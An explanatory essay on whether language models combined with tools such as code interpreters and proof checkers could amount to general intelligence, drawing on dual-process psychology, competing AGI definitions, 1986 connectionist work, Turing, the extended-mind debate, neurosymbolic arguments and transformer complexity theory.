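# Could pattern completion combined with tools amount to general intelligence?

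## Pattern completion, deliberate reasoning and tools

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing to predict what comes next, and with some further training the same skill lets it answer questions, translate and write software. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine whose mental abilities are as broad as a person's, although researchers disagree about what would qualify. In recent years developers have also connected language models to tools, which are outside programs that the model can call and read output from. Examples include search engines, code interpreters that run the programs a model writes, and proof checkers such as Lean that verify every step of a formal proof.

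The model is quick and often approximate, while the tools are exact and do only what the model's instructions specify. Some people think the two together could be enough for general intelligence. Others think slow, careful reasoning needs something that neither supplies.

### How a language model produces text

A model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word is usually one token and a rare word several. The model turns each input token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers, often dozens. In each layer, an operation called attention brings information from earlier positions into each position, and a second operation transforms the numbers at each position separately. After the last layer, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, written p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ), where x₁ to xₜ are the tokens so far.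 The software around the model picks one token, usually one of the most likely, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, building the reply one token at a time.

A pass is one trip through the model's layers. The number of layers is fixed, so the model takes the same number of sequential steps to produce its next token whether the question is the capital of France or the factors of a thirty-digit number. Only the text carries over from one pass to the next. Practical systems also store numbers from earlier passes to save time, but those numbers depend only on the text. A model that must answer at once therefore has to rely on regularities it absorbed in training and whatever it can work out in those few dozen steps.

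This is why people compare a single pass to intuition. A fluent speaker hears that a sentence is wrong before finding the rule it breaks, and a strong chess player sees a candidate move at a glance. Such judgements are fast and rest on long experience, but they leave no working to inspect, and their errors often look plausible.

The comparison can make a pass sound more trivial than it is. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, in a September 2026 interview with Musser for *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, argues that predicting the next word well takes considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar. The term "pattern completion" describes how the model produces a likely continuation in one quick pass, using regularities learned in training, but not how much those regularities contain.

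A model can also write out its working before it answers. Each token it produces becomes part of the text the next pass reads, so a model that multiplies two long numbers column by column can write down the partial products and use them later. Researchers call this intermediate text a chain of thought. A reasoning model is one that developers have also trained with reinforcement learning. They let the model attempt many problems with checkable answers and strengthened the tendencies behind the chains that ended correctly. All the working has to fit into the context window, the limited stretch of text a model can read at one time.

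### One turn of an agent's loop

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, where it acts, reads the result and acts again. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) describe an agentic model as a language model plus a harness. The harness is ordinary code that builds the prompts, processes the answers, calls the tools and tracks the state of the task. It keeps the cycle of reasoning, acting and observing going without a person at each step.

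Suppose a user asks such an agent for the smallest prime number above one million. The harness assembles a prompt from the question, some standing instructions and a description of the code interpreter, including the format for calling it. The model may write a line or two of working and then use that format to write a short program that counts up from 1,000,001 and stops at the first number for which it finds no divisor. This is a tool call, which the model produces token by token, like any other text. The harness recognises the format, halts the model and passes the program to the interpreter. The interpreter runs it and returns a number, which the harness adds to the context before restarting the model.

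Now suppose that the program tried only divisors up to 100. The interpreter runs it correctly and returns 1,000,001, which is not prime because it equals 101 × 9,901. In the text it generates next, the model may simply report that number. Or it may write that a proper test has to go up to the square root, about 1,000, correct the program and call the tool again, which then returns the right answer, 1,000,003. The loop makes it possible to catch the error, but some part of the system still has to check the result.

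"Bare model" means the language model without outside tools, though it may still write a chain of thought. "Combined system" means the model together with its harness and tools.

### System 1 and System 2

The terms "fast" and "slow" thinking come from psychology, mainly from Daniel Kahneman's 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. Booch, Fabiano and colleagues (2020) summarise the theory for computer scientists in *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI*. System 1 is fast, intuitive, imprecise and often unconscious. It handles tasks such as very simple sums or grabbing an object that is about to fall, and it accounts for about 95% of our decisions. System 2 handles harder problems, such as long calculations, and it is sequential and needs full attention. System 1 supplies hunches that save System 2 from searching every possibility. With practice, some tasks, such as reading, move from System 2 to System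 1, though for most people complicated arithmetic never does.

Treating the model as System 1 and its tools as System 2 fits the tools poorly. Booch and colleagues drew only a "very loose parallel" between System 1 and machine learning, and between System 2 and symbolic logic. In their account, a person has to recognise that a problem is beyond what intuition can handle before slow thinking starts. A code interpreter does not do this, as the prime-number example shows. It carries out the laborious steps of deliberate thought, but something else has to supervise them.

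Many psychologists also doubt that there are two systems. Standard descriptions make one system fast, unconscious, effortless and uncontrolled, and the other slow, conscious, effortful and controlled. David Melnikoff and John Bargh objected in *The Mythical Number Two* (2018) that these features do not group together this way. A practised typist, for instance, strikes the keys on purpose but without attending to them. Slowness also does not reliably separate good reasoning from bad. When Bence Bago and Wim De Neys had people answer reasoning problems against a deadline while also doing a memory task, many of those who were right after reflection had been right immediately. Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich, who defend a version of the theory, distinguish two types of processing by whether a process needs working memory, the small store that holds what a person is currently thinking about.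 They hold that speed and accuracy tend to go with one type or the other but do not define it.

It is unclear that people have a System 2, so whether a machine has one is not a very good question. It is easier to define deliberate reasoning by what the reasoner does, which is to think slowly and in steps, hold a goal, keep intermediate results, check them and change course when a check fails. One can look for each of these in a machine without deciding how many systems the human mind has.

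### Three definitions of general intelligence

Calling something "enough for general intelligence" means little without defining general intelligence. Three recent definitions are carefully argued, but they measure different things.

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that designs puzzle tests for AI, reserves the term AGI for a system that can learn whatever skills people can learn, and can do so "as efficiently as a human can" (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Efficiency could cover data, time, computing power or risk, but the foundation's newest test measures it only by the number of moves a player needs in an unfamiliar game. Under the foundation's definition, a machine could have every human skill and still fall short if it had needed vastly more experience than a person to learn each one.

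In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) focus on the range of abilities a system already has. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To measure this, they use ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, psychologists' classification of human abilities based on about a century of test results. The ten are knowledge, literacy, mathematics, three forms of memory, on-the-spot reasoning, vision, hearing and speed. Each is worth at most ten points out of 100, so a system that excels at mathematics cannot make up for an inability to remember. The definition excludes physical skills and specialised professional know-how.

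The loosest of the three comes from a *Nature* commentary, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), which requires "sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities" (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*). Breadth means ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth means strong performance within them. The commentary sets no exact threshold for what is sufficient and relies on clear cases, such as humans, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't. Erika Johnson, in an article for Chen and colleagues' university, describes how they arrange the evidence in tiers, from adequate conversation through expert problem-solving to revolutionary discoveries that few humans make. They argue that the leading language models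 already meet the first two tiers, and that nobody asks more than this of a human.

Different definitions lead to different conclusions about systems from the same few months. Chen and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that current language models have general intelligence. A few months earlier, Hendrycks and colleagues had given OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 57%, with zero for long-term memory storage. In March, according to *ARC-AGI-3*, the leading systems scored below 1% on the foundation's new test, although humans can solve every game in it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) compares several families of definition on evidence from 2024 and 2025 and finds that the claim that AGI had arrived held up only under one based on performance. One person did the scoring, but the paper seems right that the definitions measure different quantities and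 that more evidence about the systems will not by itself reconcile them.

This problem rarely arises with people, because an adult with broad competence has usually also shown an ability to learn new things from modest experience. Machines can have one without the other. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) expect AI to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others. A system with that profile will look different from each of the three angles.

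The sharpest disagreement is about efficiency. Chen and colleagues, in a passage that a reader quotes in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, say that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays just as well as one who took a year. This is true of chess but less convincing about general intelligence, where much of what we value is the ability to cope with a game that nobody has taught us. Joscha Bach, an AI researcher whom Musser quotes, argues instead that a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the whole internet. By September 2026 the dispute had moved beyond efficiency. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model needed fewer moves than the median human on 96% of the game levels, but the foundation still declined to call it AGI because the games are closed worlds with fixed rules. OpenAI's president,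 Greg Brockman, went further and guessed that people would later date the creation of AGI to about that time, in a remark that Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes.

Some critics object to judging intelligence by behaviour at all. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting at Daily Nous, revives the old counterexample of an imaginary look-up table that holds a good reply to every possible input and so behaves perfectly without being intelligent. Salvaggio adds that engineers build language models to produce convincing language, so treating that language as evidence of thought is circular. This worry has real force for conversation but much less for tasks with an outside check, and Salvaggio concedes this for computer code, which either runs or doesn't. Maudlin's table is harder to dismiss in principle, though no real machine could store it, and testing with new problems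 at least rules out the small tables that a real machine might contain.

### Three claims that people run together

"Pattern completion is enough" can mean three things.

The claim that pattern completion is enough can mean that a good enough model would correctly answer, in one pass, any question a person could work out. *ARC-AGI-3* describes base models, which answer without an extended chain of thought, as limited to recalling and blending patterns from their training data. It reports that, as of March 2026, even the newest base models did poorly on the ARC Prize Foundation's oldest puzzles, which take a person about 30 seconds each.

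It can mean that repeated passes are enough, with the model reading its own working as it goes. Systems that work this way have a much better record. According to the same paper, OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 were the first systems built on language models to show signs of fluid intelligence, the capacity to deal with new problems. Astra's September scores also fall into this category, since the harnesses managed the model's notes or its earlier reasoning but gave it no code interpreter.

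The claim that pattern completion could amount to general intelligence can also mean that repeated passes with tools are enough. When ARC Prize let Astra run programs in a sandbox, it treated the results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, with good reason, because the human players had no code interpreter.

Each claim is weaker than the one before it. If one pass were enough, repeated passes would be too, and adding tools should not change that. The reverse does not follow, and many bad arguments overlook this by using evidence about one claim to draw a conclusion about another. For example, a sceptic might show that a model gets a long multiplication wrong when it has to answer at once, and conclude that agents cannot reason. An enthusiast might point to a theorem that a model proved with thousands of calls to a proof checker, and conclude that next-word prediction can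 do mathematics unaided.

"Enough" is also ambiguous, because the third claim is about a kind of system. Today's agents could fail a test that better models of the same kind later pass. A reasoning model still produces one token per pass, but its developers have used reinforcement learning to reward chains of reasoning that reach correct answers. A sceptic may say that they trained deliberate reasoning into the pattern completer. A defender can agree, and reply that if training can put deliberation into the patterns, pattern completion did not need a separate faculty for it.

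The third claim is the one worth judging, and the assessment should start with the best case for it, which goes back to a 1986 proposal that people themselves reason by completing patterns over external symbols, such as figures on paper. The next question is what a pattern completer with tools can compute at all, because a firm limit there could settle the matter without experiments. If there is no such limit, sceptics need to explain what deliberate reasoning adds, precisely enough that someone could look for it. Testing then becomes useful. Running the same model with and without its tools shows how much each part contributes, unfamiliar problems show what the system can do when stored patterns help least, and open-ended research and professional work show how it copes without a clear goal or a checker. Each score applies to a particular combination of model, harness and tools, and anyone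 judging the claim has to establish which one first.

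## The case that pattern completion with tools is enough

The best argument for the claim is older than language models. In the 1980s a group of psychologists and computer scientists wanted to explain human thought with neural networks, programs made of many simple units that excite or inhibit one another. Such a network settles on an interpretation of its input, rather as a person recognises a face, and applies no rules of logic along the way. This left the group with an obvious problem, since people plainly can do logic. "How can we do logic if our basic operations are not logical at all?" asked Rumelhart, Smolensky and colleagues, in *Schemata and Sequential Thought Processes in PDP Models*, a chapter from 1986. (PDP stands for parallel distributed processing, their name for this kind of network.)

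They answered that people turn a hard problem into a series of easy acts of recognition, usually with the help of something to write on. Extended to machines, this becomes an argument with five premises:

1. People think mainly by matching patterns and not by applying rules of logic.
2. People nevertheless do arithmetic, logic and science. They write a problem down in a form that lets them recognise the next step, take that step on the paper, and look again.
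3. Deliberate reasoning needs nothing beyond this cycle. Reasoning in the head is the same cycle on imagined paper.
4. A language model is also good at recognising what comes next, across a very wide range of subjects.
5. A harness can give the model something to write on, and tools that carry out exact steps.

If all five premises are true, a good enough model with tools could do both the quick and the deliberate thinking that people do, and it is hard to say what else general intelligence would need. The argument depends most on the third premise, which Rumelhart and colleagues came close to claiming but never did.

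### Recognition plus paper

One of the chapter's examples, the Necker cube, shows what it means for a network to settle. The cube is a line drawing of a wire-frame cube that seems to face first one way and then the other. Rumelhart and colleagues built a network of 16 on-off units, each standing for a guess about one corner, such as "front, lower, left". Guesses that fit together strengthen each other, and guesses that conflict suppress each other. The units have 65,536 possible combinations, but when the input is weak the network almost always settles into one of two, which correspond to the two ways of seeing the cube. It does this without any unit having a rule about cubes, since each one only adds up the signals reaching it.

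According to the chapter, people have three abilities. They match patterns, settling quickly on an interpretation of what they perceive. They model the world, so they can anticipate the results of actions and events. They also manipulate their surroundings, above all by making things that represent something else. Other animals match patterns too, so Rumelhart and colleagues attribute distinctively human achievements to representation.

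Hardly anyone can see the answer to 343 × 822 the way a chess expert sees a good move, so people learn to write one number under the other. They can then see that a 6 belongs below the 3 and the 2. The chapter covers only this first step, but the remaining steps work the same way.

To multiply 343 by 822, the pupil starts with the last digit of 822, which is 2. Twice 3 is 6, twice 4 is 8 and twice 3 is 6, so the first row is 686. The middle digit is also 2 and gives the same three figures, but the pupil has learned to start that row one place further left. The row for the first digit, 8, starts two places to the left. Eight times 3 is 24, so the pupil writes 4 and carries 2. Eight times 4 is 32, and the carried 2 makes 34, so the pupil writes 4 and carries 3. Eight times 3 is 24 again, and the carried 3 makes 27, so the third row is 2744.

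```
   343
 × 822
------
   686
  686
2744
------
281946
```

The pupil then adds the columns from right to left. The first column contains only a 6. In the second, 8 and 6 make 14, so the pupil writes 4 and carries 1. In the third, 6, 8, 4 and the carried 1 make 19, and in the fourth, 6, 4 and the carried 1 make 11. In the fifth, 7 and the carried 1 make 8. The last column contains only a 2, so the answer is 281,946.

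Multiplying 343 by 822 on paper takes only nine single-digit products and a few small sums. A practised pupil recalls each of these at sight, and the layout of the page shows where to write next, so the pupil never has to grasp the whole problem at once. The paper also keeps the intermediate results, so anyone can check them for mistakes. Rumelhart and colleagues stress that people can reinterpret a representation in ways they did not first intend, and so discover solutions they had not seen before.

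Long multiplication is a convenient example, though, because it has a fixed procedure that always works, and the pupil never has to choose a method or abandon one. It shows how small acts of recognition can add up to an exact result, but it lacks most of what makes deliberate reasoning hard.

### Imagined paper

People can also multiply small numbers in their heads. Rumelhart and colleagues reply that mental arithmetic derives from written arithmetic. Someone who has often worked on paper builds an internal model of what the paper would look like after each step, and can then work on the imagined page. They apply the same idea to a syllogism in which all A are B and no C are B. A person can see that no A are C by drawing a circle for A inside a larger circle for B, with a separate circle for C outside both, or by just picturing the circles.

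This is plausible for multiplication and for circles, which people learn on paper. It is less convincing for planning a route home or working out that a friend's excuse doesn't make sense, since few of us learned to do either on paper. The chapter claims only that imagined external work is "the major way" in which people solve such problems mentally. The third premise requires it to be the only way, or any other way to be more pattern matching.

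The chapter extends the argument to language. It follows the Russian psychologist Lev Vygotsky in treating some thinking as self-instruction, in which people tell themselves what to do and then respond much as they would to someone else's instruction. It also suggests that a single network could both produce imagined sentences and react to them, so that the words chosen for one idea shape the next. A language model that reads its own chain of thought does something very similar, though its developers arrived at the method differently.

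The chapter also has a small working example of thought as simulation. One network of 67 units takes a tic-tac-toe board as input and settles on a move. It has detectors for each of the eight possible lines, including some that respond when a player has two pieces in a row. A second, nearly identical network predicts the opponent's reply. When each network's output becomes the other's input, the two play out a whole game without a board.

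Rumelhart and colleagues admit a gap in their account. Somebody had to invent the column layout for multiplication, and they say that inventing such representations may be the highest human intellectual ability. It might be evidence of abstract thinking that their "simple-minded view" leaves out. But they point out that most people never do it. Culture supplies the representations, usually by gradually modifying older ones, and schools pass them on. A language model gets them from its training text. How much the gap matters therefore depends on the definition of general intelligence. A well-educated adult can go through life without inventing a notation, but a system that must cope with anything new may sometimes have to invent one.

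The other gap is in the chapter's treatment of goals, which takes up only two paragraphs. Rumelhart and colleagues say that a pattern of activity could represent a goal and that a network could learn to set itself subgoals, but they don't show a network doing so. In their tic-tac-toe player, the goal of winning is present only in the strength of certain connections, which make the network complete its own line of three when it can. That is enough for a game with nine squares, but a week-long project needs something to maintain the goal while the plan changes, and the 1986 chapter offers little explanation of what that would be. Rumelhart and colleagues themselves call these ideas "highly speculative".

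### Turing's human computer

Turing (1936) gives a reason to think that the cycle of looking and writing can also handle harder work than multiplication. The mathematician Alan Turing wanted to define what a machine could calculate. At the time, "computer" still meant a person who did calculations, and he began by asking what such a person does.

The person works on paper divided into squares, like a child's arithmetic book. Turing simplifies the paper to a single long strip, since two dimensions are only a convenience. The person uses a finite number of different symbols and has a finite number of "states of mind". The person can also take in only a limited number of squares at once, as anyone can check by trying to tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. What the person sees and their current state of mind together determine the next step, which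 is to change a symbol or look at a nearby square, and perhaps to enter a new state of mind.

A machine can follow the same scheme. It needs one internal setting for each state of mind and a table that gives the next step for every combination of setting and visible symbols. Turing argued that such machines can calculate anything a person could by following a definite method. Each step stays simple however difficult the calculation is, because a person can write more symbols on the strip instead of using a more complicated state of mind.

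Turing then removed even the state of mind. Suppose the person keeps breaking off, forgets everything, and comes back later. They can still continue the work if they leave a note explaining how. In the extreme case they do one step per sitting, and each note must contain enough instruction for them to carry out that step and write the next note. Everything about the progress of the work is then on paper.

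A language model is in nearly the same position. Its text has to serve as both the squared paper and the note because nothing else carries over between passes. This is a better reason to take the fourth and fifth premises seriously than any resemblance between neural networks and brains. There are formal results on how much of this power a real model with a limited context window has. Even in the ideal case, Turing explained how someone carries out a method, not how they come up with one, so the gap over new representations remains.

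### Whether a notebook can be part of a mind

Someone could accept all this and still credit the paper or the program with the work, rather than the system using it. *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998), by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, argues against separating a thinker from its tools in this way. It begins with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. According to figures it takes from David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, turning a shape through 90 degrees in the imagination takes about a second, while turning it on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, which replaces work they would otherwise do in their heads.

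Clark and Chalmers draw a principle from such cases, which philosophers now call the parity principle. It holds that if something outside the head plays a role we would readily call part of thinking had it happened inside, it is part of thinking. Their examples include long multiplication with pen and paper, for which they cite the same 1986 work on neural networks.

Clark and Chalmers extend the principle from processes to beliefs with a story about Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. To get to the Museum of Modern Art, Otto looks up the address, 53rd Street, while Inga, who has a normal memory, recalls it. We say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers say the same of Otto before he opened the notebook, because it does for him what memory does for her. It matters that he rarely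 acts without consulting the notebook, can get at the information easily, and trusts what he finds. He also endorsed each entry when he wrote it, though they are less sure that this is necessary.

"The Extended Mind" considers the objection that a mind consists only of what a person can bring to any task, and that everything else is an add-on. The paper agrees that this portable core is worth studying but denies that it is the whole mind, because what matters is whether a resource is reliably available. Brains are not perfectly reliable either, since sleep and drunkenness temporarily impair them.

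Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, object that using a thing does not make it part of the thinker. They open with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to a mathematician. They point out that nerve cells connect to the muscles they control without being part of those muscles. They argue that showing a notebook is part of a mind would require an account of what makes any process mental, and they concede that psychology has no settled account. They suggest that thinking involves contents whose meaning doesn't come from convention, unlike ink on a page, which means something only because people agree that it does.

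In his reply, *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, Clark attributes much of the quarrel to "mutual failures of communication". He later put his case in terms of ownership, in a passage quoted in *Notes on Clark's Review 4* (2010), a post on a blog critical of his view. He argued that the dense exchange of information between the two halves of the brain helps to explain why they count as parts of one larger system, and that a similar connection could make an outside resource part of a person's system. The post objects that owning something does not settle what kind of thing it is, since a person can own a mere tool.

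Adams and Aizawa seem right that a connection alone proves little. But the claim about language models is that the whole system reasons, which can be true even if the interpreter doesn't think, just as a brain can think without any single nerve cell thinking. The parity principle removes one bad reason for rejecting that claim, which is that part of the work happened outside the model.

Otto's notebook resembles memory only if he trusts it more or less automatically. This condition fits deliberate reasoning badly, because a careful reasoner should sometimes withhold that trust. The agent searching for a prime above one million would have given a wrong answer if it had trusted its interpreter that way.

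### The language model as the intuitive part

In *Tools Are All You Need*, the computer scientist Henry Kautz (2024) argues that a language model with reasoning tools is sufficient for true artificial intelligence, and he means the title literally. The model supplies what Kautz, following Kahneman, calls Type I thinking, which includes recognition, fluent language, translation and most of what people call generalisation. Outside programs supply the slow, exact Type II thinking. Neural networks could in principle learn to do this work too, but Kautz calls building a theorem prover out of one "computationally perverse" and sees no reason to ignore two thousand years of formal logic and seventy years of automated theorem proving.

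Kautz illustrates the division of labour with a puzzle. Alice, Bob and Charles own three houses in a row, A, B and C, and each has a bird, a cat or a dog. Alice owns the cat, the dog's house is not next to the cat's, and Charles lives to the right of Alice. Working alone, GPT-4 wrote down an arrangement that satisfied every clue, but rejected it in favour of one that put the dog next door to the cat.

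Kautz then told the model how to call a satisfiability solver, a program that takes a logical formula and either finds values that make it true or reports that there are none. The model translated the clues into a formula, the solver returned a correct arrangement, and the model explained it in English. The puzzle has a second solution if "to the right" means anywhere to the right, as the model translated it, because Bob and Charles can then swap houses. The solver returned only one solution because the model's call requested only one. It solved the formula correctly, but the formula didn't include the convention that a puzzle normally has a single answer.

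Two harder cases show how much Kautz contributed. In a puzzle about four ambassadors, GPT-4 left out the unstated assumption that no two of them share a tie colour or a speciality, until Kautz explained how such puzzles work. In another, Jack is looking at Anne and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not, and the task is to determine whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one. To prove that the answer is yes, one assumes that it is no and looks for a contradiction. GPT-4 instead included the conclusion among the facts it gave the solver. After a few sentences of instruction, it set the problem up correctly and the solver found the contradiction.

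So the model could use a representation well once it had one, much as Rumelhart and colleagues said of people. This is a fair defence of Kautz, because pupils don't discover proof by contradiction for themselves either. Kautz was also writing before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and says that models still need to be taught to recognise many more kinds of problem. But the general claim that pattern completion with tools is enough goes well beyond a case study in which an expert in logic was there to correct the set-up.

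Engineers often hold a more modest version of this view. In *LLMs as Parts of Systems*, Marc Brooker of Amazon Web Services argues that whether a language model can solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, matters less than whether a system built with one can. He says such systems have solved it for several generations of models. Tools help even with counting the letter r in a word. A weak model that can write a program to do this gets the count right, while a stronger model that counts unaided costs about a million times as much per example. Brooker is writing about useful systems and does not claim that they amount to general intelligence.

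These modern versions replace paper with code. A pupil who multiplies 343 by 822 on paper carries out every step and uses the paper only to record them, while a code interpreter carries out the steps itself. A model that writes out long multiplication in its chain of thought is therefore the closer match to the 1986 pupil. A model that writes a one-line program and reads back 281,946 is more like someone with a pocket calculator. So the 1986 argument mainly supports repeated passes over the model's own text. The case for adding an interpreter rests more on Kautz and Brooker's point that exact work takes less computation and is more reliable outside the network.

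### The neurosymbolic reading

This difference allows an opposite interpretation of the same successes. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, has long argued for neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic programs. Symbolic programs, which include nearly all ordinary software, apply explicit rules to explicit symbols. On this view, a model's need for a code interpreter shows that pattern completion was not enough and that symbols were necessary.

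In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus says neural networks lack three things. The first is variables, as in y = 3x + 2, where a rule works for any number. The second is structured representations, which reliably distinguish "horse rides astronaut" from "astronaut rides horse". The third is something like a database, which keeps facts about an individual separate from facts about its kind. Marcus warned in a 2001 book that systems without this would overgeneralise, and regards the false statements that language models invent as the result. Programming languages and databases already have these features, so a model can gain them by calling those tools.

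On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming agent. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus describes one component as classical symbolic AI. It has 3,167 lines, much of them one large set of if-then rules with 486 branch points. Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026) cites an estimate by researchers in Abu Dhabi and London that 98.4% of the code is infrastructure around a simple loop, in which the model outputs a request and the program carries it out. In an interview that November, Marcus said that every company now surrounds its models with ordinary programming and none wants to admit it.

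These figures are less telling than they look, because lines of code don't measure reasoning, just as the number of procedures in an office doesn't show where its good ideas come from. The Infobae column, whose author builds agents for companies, compares them with the expert systems of the 1980s, whose rules contained a specialist's knowledge. In today's agents the model contains that knowledge, while the harness manages permissions, tools and memory and contains no knowledge of the subject.

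There is better evidence that symbolic methods contribute to problem-solving itself. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger tested a program with no neural network on ARC-AGI-2, the second generation of the ARC Prize Foundation's puzzles. The program searches for short programs that explain the examples in each puzzle, and it scored 13.33% on the public set at a cost of $0.000035 per task. Combined with the neural system that had won the previous year's contest, it reached 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, and Case and Danger report that the pair did better than either alone. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus points to a hybrid planner that used nearly a hundred times less energy than purely neural rivals, while conceding that its makers built it for one purpose. These results show that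 symbolic methods help, but not that neural networks need them.

Some prominent researchers think adding tools is the wrong direction. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in his well-known essay *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods that exploit more computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. More recently, he said that a hand-crafted symbolic element "is probably a mistake", as Scientific American reported. Brooker replies that a model given an interpreter still has to discover what to do with it, so the interpreter doesn't build in anyone's theory of thought.

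Marcus and Kautz disagree less than their slogans suggest. Both want neural networks to recognise patterns and symbolic programs to calculate. Kautz thinks this combination is enough, while Marcus calls hybrids a starting point and also wants explicit knowledge, better reasoning and models of how the world works. So one can accept that symbolic programs are essential and still believe that a language model with tools could be generally intelligent.

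### What would separate the two readings

The success of a model combined with tools doesn't settle whether pattern completion is enough, because both sides expect it. When Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, the proof came as about 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* contrasts the fuzzy, statistical model with Lean's checker, which uses an older, strictly literal kind of computation. A follower of Rumelhart can say that a pattern completer found the proof and used Lean as a person uses paper, while Marcus can say that nobody would have trusted the proof without a symbolic program. Both statements are true, so choosing between the two views depends on how much the checker guided the search rather than just confirming the result at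 the end.

A more useful experiment would take away every program that executes rules and leave the model only its own text. The task should require long, exact work, and the examples should get steadily longer. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and errors are independent and never corrected, it gets n steps right with probability pⁿ. It would then complete a thousand steps about 37% of the time at 99.9% accuracy per step, and about 90% of the time at 99.99%. A model that notices and corrects its own errors can do much better than this formula implies.

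The 1986 argument would be stronger if further training let models reliably solve longer and longer problems, until an interpreter saved only time and money, whereas the neurosymbolic reading would be stronger if models kept failing at about the same length despite more training and more room to write, and an interpreter immediately fixed the problem. People are a reasonable standard for reliability, since few of us could do a thousand steps of long multiplication without a mistake.

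GPT-6 Astra's success at the ARC-AGI-3 games without a code interpreter somewhat supports the first outcome. However, the games don't require long, exact calculation, and Marcus could answer that the harness managing the model's notes is itself a symbolic program. If any surrounding code counts as symbolic AI, then no result could count against the neurosymbolic reading, because even the step that picks the next token is ordinary code. The reading is testable only if its proponents specify which symbolic operations are essential, such as applying a rule to variables, so that an experimenter can remove those and leave the routine code in place.

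Even then, a network that passed might have learned internally to handle variables exactly. Marcus could fairly call that symbol manipulation, and Rumelhart's followers could fairly say that pattern learning had produced it. They would still disagree about whether engineers must build the symbols by hand or can leave them to training.

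## What a pattern completer with tools can compute

A proof that a language model with tools could never carry out some kind of reasoning would settle the question without any experiments. Theorists have found limits for a model that must answer in one pass, and for a model whose memory cannot grow. They have found no limits for a model that can keep calling a code interpreter, beyond those of computers in general. This gives only limited support to the claim that such a model could be generally intelligent, because some very simple devices have no further limits either.

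### One pass

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which process text through layers of attention. Theorists study what a transformer can compute by fixing the number of layers and letting the input length grow.

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) start from their earlier proof that a transformer answering as soon as it has read its input can only solve problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that a circuit of simple gates can solve in a fixed number of layers, though the layers can get wider as the input grows. The gates compute "and", "or", "not" and "majority", which is on when more than half of its inputs are on.

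A TC⁰ circuit is good at counting votes because it can look at all the votes at once. It is worse at tasks in which each step depends on the one before. For example, suppose a conjuror hides a ball under one of five cups and then swaps pairs of cups. The obvious way to find the ball from a list of the swaps is to follow it one swap at a time. Most complexity theorists believe that no TC⁰ circuit can do this for lists of every length, but this has not been proved.

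The theorem concerns sequences of every length, and a fixed number of layers can still handle long ones. If each layer combines neighbouring stretches of swaps, the length covered doubles with each layer, so ten layers are enough for 1,024 swaps and twenty for about a million. A model with dozens of layers that loses track of the ball after fifty swaps has therefore failed to learn this shortcut, and the theorem doesn't explain its failure.

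Long multiplication is a similar case. It lies inside TC⁰, so Merrill and Sabharwal's bound does not rule out a model multiplying long numbers without writing out intermediate steps, and when models get such problems wrong, there is usually another cause. This result depends on the precision of the numbers inside the model. Merrill and Sabharwal let that precision grow slowly with the length of the text. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) keeps it fixed, as it is in a real model, and finds that the model then cannot do arithmetic on numbers of unlimited length.

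### Working written out

The model does better when it can write before it answers. It can note where the ball is after each swap, and each note depends only on the previous note and the next swap. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much a transformer gains from different amounts of writing, again assuming the standard conjectures.

| Tokens of working, for an input of length n | Roughly, for n = 1,000 | What the transformer can do |
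|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| In proportion to log n | 10 | Little more than with none |
| In proportion to n | 1,000 | Any task that needs only a fixed number of internal states, such as following the ball |
| In proportion to n² | 1,000,000 | Tell whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets |
| Any fixed power of n | Depends on the power | Exactly the problems in the class P |

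P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps no greater than some fixed power of the input's length. Theorists often use P as a rough stand-in for "feasible", although the definition also allows algorithms that are too slow to be practical, such as one that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps on an input of length n.

Behind the table is a more general result. If CoT(t(n)) stands for the problems a transformer can solve with t(n) tokens of working, then

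TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n).

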